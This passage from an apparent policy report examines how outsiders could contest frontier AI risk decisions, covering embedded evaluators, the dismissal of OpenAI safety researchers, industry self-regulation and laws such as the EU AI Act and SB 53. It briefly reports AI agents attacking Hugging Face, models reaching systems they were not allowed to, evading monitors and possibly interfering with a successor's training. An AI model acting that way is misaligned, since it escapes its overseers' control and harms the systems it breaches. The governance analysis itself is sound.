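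Other critics might accept the trial but reject the threshold. A patients' group, for example, could argue that a rise from 20% to 28% is already too much. Someone who accepts the list, the evidence and the threshold might still oppose the release because the company justifies it mainly by arguing that a rival's model is just as dangerous.

| Challenge | Standing: who may bring it | Access: what they must see | Deadline | Neutral judge | Remedy |
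|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing threat | Anyone with a specific scenario | The list of threats and reasons for exclusions | None, since new threats can appear at any time | Risk specialists and people exposed to the threat | The company assesses the threat |
| Weak evidence | Researchers with relevant skills | Test methods, group sizes and results | Before release, and again if new evidence appears | Scientists with no stake in the company or its rivals | A larger or better test |
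| The threshold | Groups representing people who bear the risk | The threshold and the reasons for it | Each time the company revises it | A regulator or legislature | A new threshold |
| The decision to release | Public-interest groups and public authorities | A public summary, with the full report for the judge | A fixed period before release | A regulator or court | Conditions, delay or withdrawal |

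A gap in any one column can defeat a challenge. A group with perfect evidence but no standing can only comment on the decision. A missing remedy has a similar effect. For example, Anthropic has not promised to answer the disagreements that its outside reviewers publish.

Deadlines should apply to both the critic and the company. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises work by the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who distinguish a contestation rule, under which lawmakers fix the notice and time limits in advance, from a contestation standard, which creates a right to contest but leaves the details for later. If a company sets those details, it can give critics a week to object and itself a year to answer. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so a five-month challenge might end after the next report had replaced the disputed one. Allowing 30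 days to object, 30 to answer and 30 to decide would just fit within three months.

The judge also needs a standard for judging the decision. Cohen and Suzor warn that giving more groups the right to sue will achieve little unless the law sets limits that a court can apply. If the law only requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, the court can check whether the company followed the framework but not whether the framework was good enough. This is another reason for a public authority to set the risk tolerance.

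### Evaluators inside the companies

The biggest obstacle to challenging a company's evidence is that only the company can see most of it. The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September 2026 would address this. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for such evaluators to be credible. Frontier companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose their methods and access, and be able to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

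In October, Anthropic moved further towards its pledge by admitting a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, on terms close to those of its own staff. METR will publish its conclusions about the risks, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model helped someone make a toxin would be dangerous. This power falls short of full editorial control, but readers would have more reason to trust the redactions if a third party approved them.

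On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI offered access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the two organisations agreed on the run in advance.

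Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

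Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would learn that information is missing, but not what it is. This is much better than saying nothing, because it gives a journalist or legislator a specific question to ask.

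Organisations called "evaluators" also do different jobs. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give outsiders an independent check in the way METR's might.

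Embedded evaluators improve access and the quality of the evidence for someone who wants to challenge a risk report. But each company chooses whom to admit, so the arrangement gives no one else standing, and publishing a criticism does not guarantee a remedy.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators rely on employees who will tell them where to look. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues on its safety team, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

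*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed the specific reasons for the dismissals.

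The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

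Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and understood that senior staff supported the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

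An outsider cannot tell which account is right without the evidence. A company that holds dangerous information must be able to dismiss employees who mishandle it, and a safety researcher can break a legitimate rule. But the company that made the accusation also judged it, and its remaining employees have to guess what is allowed.

Cohen and Suzor warned in 2024 that internal gatekeepers need protection from arbitrary dismissal. They suggest whistleblower protections, legally required posts, and appointment by shareholders or independent committees. At OpenAI, such protection could mean that an independent panel hears the evidence in private before a safety researcher's dismissal takes effect, then publishes whether the company has shown good cause. If OpenAI's account is correct, such a panel would have helped it too, because the public would not have had to take the company's word.

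In their letter, Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside auditors' access. OpenAI did not end the work, as its November agreement with METR shows. The new evaluators can see more than most outsiders ever have but less than Altman's pledge suggested, so whether access has narrowed depends on which of the two is the baseline. Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be a very small burden for the company.

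### A standards body with no regulator behind it

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set AI safety standards. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

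Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

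A common standard would make the companies' thresholds easier to compare. But Austin objects that self-regulation by FINRA works only because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. The new authority has no equivalent overseer. The SEC generally invites public comment on proposed FINRA rules before deciding whether to approve them, so investors who think a rule is too weak can object to an agency that is independent of the brokers. Without such an agency, people who think an AI testing standard is too weak would have to complain to the body that wrote it.

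Under the certification plan, the three companies would help run the body that decides who is qualified to audit them, and an auditor who had embarrassed one of them might worry about losing its certificate. Even before this plan, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) doubted in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that industry-wide initiatives could count as independent when the leading developers provided nearly all the money. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set risk thresholds as well as check them.

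李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, describes concern among rival developers that the authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for those building open-source models. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, but the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models it covers later. The working group has not decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would share the work with the government's testing centre.

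The founders could fix some of these problems before the launch by publishing draft standards for comment, reserving seats for people the companies did not choose, and letting members publish dissenting opinions, which Cohen and Suzor recommend for standards bodies generally. The power to compel companies would still have to come from a regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create such a regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone is ready to certify them.

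### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

According to Austin, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating AI companies over possible harms to consumers. The FTC opened the inquiry quietly, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, revealed it on 30 September. Several of the companies under investigation had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, the day before.

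Unlike an invited evaluator, the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. But it would examine whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The FTC might have a case against a company that promised a safeguard and did not provide it. A company that openly accepted a high risk of a pandemic would be harder to accuse of deception, and it might respond to an inquiry by promising less.

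The FTC's neutrality is also in doubt. President Trump had threatened AI companies with the government's criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development, and Ferguson joined the White House task force on AI while investigating some of the companies the task force deals with. Austin quotes an FTC official who wanted the United States to win the AI race "absolutely". An agency with that goal might punish caution more readily than recklessness. Members of the public can send the FTC complaints and evidence, but they do not decide what it investigates or when it stops.

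More directly, campaigners could ask a court to stop companies from developing the most dangerous models. Unlike the FTC's inquiry, a lawsuit would let them choose the question, and if they won, the court could enforce a remedy.

Such a case would face obstacles that Cohen and Suzor identified. Claimants need a recognised legal ground, proof that the defendant is responsible and, in some places, a concrete injury rather than a possible one. California, for example, generally requires private parties who sue under its unfair competition law to have lost money or property. Claimants would struggle to show such a loss from a catastrophe that has not happened. A nonprofit might more easily show that it had spent money responding to AI's existing harms, but that would be an awkward basis for stopping the development of future models.

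The remedy would also be very large. A judge who found a safety assessment inadequate might order a company to repeat it, but would probably hesitate to halt a whole industry's research under a general consumer law. A suit could still be useful if it got far enough for the court to order the companies to hand over internal documents. However, executives might stop warning the public in plain language if claimants could use those warnings as evidence against them.

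### Organised interests and competitors

Giving outsiders more channels to contest decisions may mainly help people who already know how to use them. Cohen and Suzor cite a study of public participation platforms in Madrid and Taiwan, which found that well-connected groups of citizens exploited the rules. An industry association whose 20 members pay £50,000 each has £1 million for lawyers and experts. The people who would die in a pandemic vastly outnumber the association's members, but they have no organisation to represent them, and most don't know they are at risk.

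Cohen and Suzor reply that groups will coordinate anyway, and that rules written for individuals only hide the coordination. They would rather recognise groups openly and use objective criteria to decide who may take part. Suppose a panel can hear 10 challenges a quarter, and an industry association files 40 while a carers' charity files one. If the panel chooses at random, the charity has a 24% chance of a hearing. A limit of two per organisation would leave three challenges, and the panel could hear them all. The association could respond by having each of its 20 members file two, so the panel would also need to combine challenges that make the same point. Public money for groups without wealthy members would help more than either rule, though whoever distributed it would gain influence over which groups survived.

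Competitors have an even stronger motive to abuse the process. If a model would earn $500 million a month, a rival that spends $1 million on legal work to delay it by two months costs its maker $1 billion. The panel should accept technical evidence from rivals, who may understand the dangers better than anyone, but should not let them trigger a delay. It should also make challengers disclose who funds them, so that a rival can't act through a friendly campaign group.

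Not every challenge should delay a release. Suppose critics claim that a model adds a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 200 expected deaths a year. A panel thinks there is a 10% chance the critics are right and needs two months to find out. Given that estimate, delaying the release for two months would prevent about 3 expected deaths. But the model would also help develop medicines that save 60 people a year, so the same delay would lead to about 10 deaths.

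If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when the panel decides. Releasing it during the review then adds about 3 expected deaths (10% of 200 deaths a year, for a sixth of a year), fewer than the 10 lives lost by waiting. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back. Over ten years, the same 10% chance comes to 200 expected deaths, or 140 after subtracting the 60 lives the medicines would save if the critics were right, so waiting is clearly better. A sensible rule would automatically pause irreversible releases when a challenge passes an initial check, but let reversible ones go ahead unless the panel found an urgent danger.

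### When a challenge comes too late

An appeal cannot help someone who has died, and after a pandemic the courts might be too disrupted to hear one. A right to appeal that begins on release day may also miss earlier dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model interferes with its successor's training.

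This objection applies to appeals made after a harm, but not to challenges brought beforehand. Almada's idea of contesting choices during development suggests a timetable for frontier models. Outsiders could challenge the list of threats before a large training run begins, which requires no secret information. Vetted specialists could challenge the evidence before the company starts using the model internally. The public could challenge the case for release during a fixed period before launch.

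The middle stage is the hardest for outsiders to contest, because they usually do not know that the model exists. Only employees and embedded evaluators could warn of a danger in time, so their independence matters more for irreversible harms than for a rejected job application. An evaluator who finds in the second week that a model is evading its monitors can tell the company at once and the public later. To prevent an accident in the third week, the evaluator would also need the right to call an urgent review by someone with the power to stop the training run.

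## What laws and voluntary commitments require

A carers' charity, a union of water engineers, a foreign government or an evaluator inside an AI company can call an urgent review only if the company has agreed to this or a law requires it. Any of them can send a developer their views on a risk, but a handful of laws, codes and promises determine whom the developer must hear, at which step of risk management, and what it must do with their views.

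### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under paragraph II, each company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and should do so "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The document defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "trusted actors", so each company decides who counts as one. A company that consulted only former employees and a friendly consultant could therefore claim to have met the commitment.

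Paragraph VIII covers more people but requires less. Companies have to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks and in judging the company's safety framework. A company can comply by saying that none of them do. The requirement still has some value, because journalists can compare the answers, and a company may consult outsiders to avoid admitting that it hadn't. There is little sign of such consultation so far. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks in 2025, almost none described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

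The commitments are firmer once a company has set its thresholds. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. But it may change its approach later, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### Participation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 9 requires the software's provider to run a risk management system. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues write in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* that neither article mentions participation.

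The researchers searched the recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding, for words such as "stakeholder", "affected" and "consult". The search found 101 recitals, and the researchers checked whether any proposals for participation became duties in the articles. They found no binding duty to do more than inform people. Only Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, explicitly suggests that stakeholders should take part.

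In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, law professors Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) are more hopeful about the Act. They point to a recital under which organisations "could" involve representatives of affected groups in the Article 27 assessment. This might encourage organisations that are already willing, but it puts no pressure on the rest. Most private employers would not have to carry out the assessment anyway, because Article 27 applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services.

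The Act gives outsiders a role in its enforcement through an advisory forum, balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests, which gives regulators stakeholders' views on how to apply the law. However, its members must have "recognised expertise in the field of AI", a requirement that Kaminski and Malgieri think may favour policy experts over people with direct experience. A carer rejected by hiring software, for example, would probably not qualify.

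Europe's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires more of the employer. An organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data must assess the effects and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Under official guidelines, a survey may be enough, and an organisation that goes ahead against those views should record its reasons. It doesn't have to publish those reasons, and regulators do not review every assessment.

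The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A rejected applicant therefore has a better legal basis for challenging a decision than for influencing the system's design.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The duties for hiring software were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

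### The EU Code of Practice

Ullstein and colleagues did not examine the rules for general-purpose models, because the code that explains how to comply with them had not yet appeared. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

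The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. It lists public participation as one way to gather background information about a risk, alongside web searches, literature reviews and expert panels. "Lay interviews, surveys, community consultations" come last in the list, after an "and/or", so a company can use web searches without consulting anyone.

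If a company does consult people, it has to use what it learns. Suppose it interviews water engineers, who describe a way to disable a treatment plant. The company must take this into account when it identifies risks and designs its tests.

Companies also set their own criteria for accepting a risk. For each of the main risks, a company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin. The chapter requires an estimate of probability and severity, but the estimate can be as vague as "moderate", so a company could comply without stating a tolerance such as 1 in 100,000 per year. Nobody outside the company has to agree to its tiers.

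It does have to tell the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, whether input from outsiders informed its decision to go ahead. This resembles the "if at all" question from Seoul, except that the answer goes to a regulator.

The chapter is much stricter about external evaluation. Before releasing a model, a company must have it tested by qualified evaluators who do not depend on the company financially or in any other way. The company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it starts looking early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

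After release, companies usually have to give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, so a researcher who meets the criteria has grounds to complain if rejected. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

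The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A company must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it need not explain why the company went ahead or whether it took anyone else's views into account. It may also omit details a statistician would want, such as how many novices took part in a biology trial.

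Even the AI Office may not receive the full report until launch day. In some cases, the company can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. Critics therefore can't count on seeing the evidence in time to contest a release.

### Guidance and disclosure in the United States

The most generous provisions for outsiders are in the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. As Kaminski and Malgieri describe it, affected communities can help to map the risks, depending on how risky the system is. People outside the company can also help to "designate boundaries for AI operation", which is close to helping set the risk tolerance. Users and affected communities should be able to "report problems and appeal system outcomes", and organisations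 should use this feedback when they evaluate a system.

An employer that followed all this would involve carers before buying hiring software and answer their complaints, but no law requires it to do so. Kaminski and Malgieri still expect the framework to be influential, partly because later regulation may build on it.

A requirement to consult can easily weaken during drafting. In December 2023, California's privacy agency discussed a rule for businesses that use automated decision-making. A business that had consulted nobody outside would have had to explain why and describe its other safeguards. By November 2024, the proposed text provided only that a risk assessment "may involve external parties". This change removed even the slight inconvenience that the earlier version would have imposed on businesses that did not consult.

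California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. Like the Seoul commitments, the law does not require companies to involve outsiders, only to disclose whether they did.

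SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so the developer still decides what probability is acceptable. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company whose model earned $500 million a month would earn that in about an hour and a half, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

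Members of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only after it has happened. Employees can report concerns earlier, and the law protects those responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to report a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who took the same concern to METR might have to rely on other laws, even though METR may be better able to judge whether the concern is justified.

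### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

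The auditor is the only outsider in this arrangement and reports to the board. None of the four layers includes a report to the public or a role for affected people.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

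In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

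If the companies keep to these dates, the auditors will arrive at least a month before the standards are due. This could be useful if they comment on the standards while the companies are still writing them. But an auditor who only checks whether a company meets its own standards may approve very weak controls. Suppose a company's standard is to detect half of its models' attempts to enter outside computer systems without permission. If the models make 200 attempts in a year and the company misses 100, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works as intended. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems they were not supposed to, so how strict the standards are matters in practice.

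### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, compares three frontier AI proposals. Each would introduce an outside regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties.

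Liability would let injured people sue, but only after the harm. A regulator could involve the public earlier. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and consider comments from anyone, and a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. If Congress let the regulator set a risk tolerance this way, a patients' group could argue for a stricter one and expect a reply. But the regulator might approve a particular model without public comment, so the group might influence the risk tolerance and still have no say in how the regulator applied it.

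Another bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, deals with participation directly. Ullstein and colleagues note that it would require developers to "meaningfully consult" relevant stakeholders when they assess an algorithm's impact. Versions of the bill have been before Congress since 2019, and it was reintroduced in June 2025. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be introduced again.

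### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Status | Whom the developer or user must hear | At which step | Effect of their input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | "Trusted actors" of the company's choice | Setting thresholds | None specified |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law | Nobody, though some users "could" involve affected groups | Assessing effects on rights | None specified |
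| GDPR | Law | People whose data the system uses, where appropriate | Before processing, and after some automated decisions | The organisation considers their views, and a person can contest a decision |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Testing before release and monitoring afterwards | The company tells the AI Office whether and how they influenced its decision |
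| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Nobody, though it recommends involving affected communities | Most steps | Feedback informs evaluation, but nobody enforces this |
| SB 53 | Law | Nobody before release | Incident reporting after release | The state receives reports from the public |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | Checking internal controls | A board committee makes sure problems are fixed |
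| Three frontier AI proposals | Not law | A federal regulator | Evaluation | The government could block a model |

Technical specialists benefit most from the instruments compared here. The Code of Practice gives them access and some protection, and the accord gives them a role. The GDPR and the NIST framework offer affected people the most, but neither was written for frontier models. No instrument in force requires developers to let the people exposed to a catastrophic risk help decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

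Starting with specialists is defensible because they can find flaws in a biology trial that most members of the public would miss. A law that required wide consultation before anyone knew how to run it well might also produce many useless meetings. But these reasons don't justify letting companies choose the tiers themselves.

### What makes a duty to consult effective

Kaminski and Malgieri trace the weakness of these provisions to an odd alliance. Some supporters of participation want communities to have real control over technology, including the power to refuse it. Others prefer light regulation, in which companies manage their own risks, partly by consulting people. Both groups can support a law that mentions stakeholders, but the second has little reason to want detailed duties, so the law often vaguely suggests participation instead of requiring it.

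They therefore want lawmakers to "harden the law". A small change to the Code of Practice could do this. The Code lists community consultation as one option among eight. It could instead require companies to use at least one method that involves affected people, and to publish what those people said and how the company responded. A company could still reject their advice, but it would have to give reasons that others could criticise.

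A law also has to specify who takes part, and Kaminski and Malgieri argue that this depends on the purpose of participation. A hiring software vendor that wants to improve its product should look for people who know how it fails, such as carers and recruiters. If the aim is democratic control, the participants should represent everyone the decision affects. If the law only requires "stakeholders" to take part, the vendor can comply by inviting its biggest customers.

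A Seattle law sets a more precise duty by specifying who takes part and what they must produce. City departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A seven-member working group assesses how each request would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five members must represent organisations that serve or protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. The group only advises, but it does so before the purchase, when elected councillors can still refuse.

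Clear rules are not enough if participants lack money or expertise. Seattle's group is one of a number of American community boards that advise on policing, which Kaminski and Malgieri describe as generally under-resourced. They cite a national study that cast doubt on the usefulness of many of these boards. For AI, a duty to consult would probably need to include paying participants and giving them an independent expert to explain the company's evidence, because otherwise the company's staff would be the only people present who understood it.

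Kaminski and Malgieri also want participation in particular systems to inform wider policy. If carers in ten companies report the same fault in hiring software, a regulator should hear about it and consider changing the rule for every employer. Civil society groups had some say in policy when they commented on several drafts of the Code of Practice. But the final text leaves companies to set their own tiers, so those groups have no guaranteed way to comment on the numbers in them, which matter most.

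The most ambitious proposal in "Democratising AI risk management" is to treat affected people as rights holders, with rights that include a collective right to contest AI systems. Under the GDPR, each of the 56 applicants whom the software wrongly rejected would have to bring her own challenge. With a collective right, a carers' charity could bring a single case for all of them, and a successful challenge could change the software or stop the employer from using it.

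A group right of this kind works best when a system harms people who can be identified. A pandemic could affect anyone, so a law that gave rights to "impacted stakeholders" would give them to everyone without saying who could use them. For risks like that, lawmakers would have to name a body to act for everyone, such as a legislature or a citizens' assembly, and give it the right to see the company's evidence before it releases the system.

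## A participatory risk assessment of one frontier model

A body that acts for everyone exposed to a risk needs a timetable as well as a right to see the evidence. If its members first meet a week before release, they can do little except approve. This section follows an invented frontier model from the plan to train it until six months after its release, to show what a workable timetable might look like. The case is set in a country whose legislature has created both a citizens' assembly on AI and a regulator that can stop a model. No country works this way yet, and all the dates and figures are made up.

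### Four tasks and a timetable

The suggestion that an assembly could set limits in advance for emergencies is part of a wider division of labour into four tasks. The first is to state what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Assemblies suit this task because it depends more on debate about purposes than on technical knowledge, and members can take their time. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate did something similar when it turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals and considered who should bear the burden.

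Assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing an incident. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, specialists have to find out how within hours, and explaining the details to a large lay group could help the next attacker. Officials also have to choose an emergency response quickly, but they still need public authority to act. An assembly can give them that authority by agreeing beforehand on what they may do, and it can review afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

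Deciding whether to go ahead with a particular model is not one of the four tasks. It combines a judgement about tolerable risk with an estimate of the actual risk, so in the invented case it belongs to the regulator, who has to answer to both the assembly and the evaluators.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they see | What they can do | Time | What the developer must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
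| Before any plan | 100 residents chosen by lottery | Public evidence on harms and benefits | Recommend a risk tolerance and emergency limits, on which the legislature must vote | Three months' briefing, then three weekends | Members' written questions |
| Plan to train | Anyone with a specific threat in mind | The list of threats and planned tests | Ask the regulator to add a threat or a test | 30 days | Every distinct objection, within 14 days |
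| Training | Independent evaluators, watched by six assembly members | The model and all test results | Trigger a pause by the regulator | Tests every two weeks | Why training should resume |
| Internal use | The same evaluators and six members | Full results and the plan for using the model | Advise the regulator, who can allow, limit or refuse use | 14 days | Each of the evaluators' findings |
| Release | The whole assembly, evaluators and outside groups | A neutral summary, with the full report for evaluators and the six | Object, after which the regulator must decide and give reasons | 30 days | The assembly's objections and outside challenges |
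| Incident | Evaluators, engineers and the regulator | Logs and affected systems | Act within the limits set in advance | Hours to days | Requests for data, at once |
| Review | The whole assembly, about half of it new | The record of decisions | Make findings on which the legislature must vote | Two weekends, six months after release | Every finding, within 30 days |

The evaluators in the table have the employee-like access that Amodei wants the law to require. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this access as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessment, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. A law based on these principles could provide for most of the technical work in the case, but it would still need to create the assembly.

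### Can 100 residents understand the subject?

The size of the assembly, its two-year terms and its three-month briefing come from the council Frazier proposed. His council would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public, rather than draft its own, while a government testing centre checked how models trained on each one behaved. The members in the invented case have a similarly limited job. They recommend that no model add more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, and leave it to experts to estimate whether a model does.

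Critics will doubt that people chosen by lottery can do even this. The closest precedent dates from 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared that modified bacteria might escape. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the city council created a board of residents to judge the danger to public health. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council also voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on only the more dangerous experiments.

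James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in his memo to the council why he had appointed neither partisans nor scientists (City of Cambridge, 1976). He expected partisans to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members, and thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists without fixed views. His appointees included a structural engineer, a nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a businessman who had been mayor. They could request laboratory designs and reports from the universities' own safety committees, and hire consultants with Sullivan's approval.

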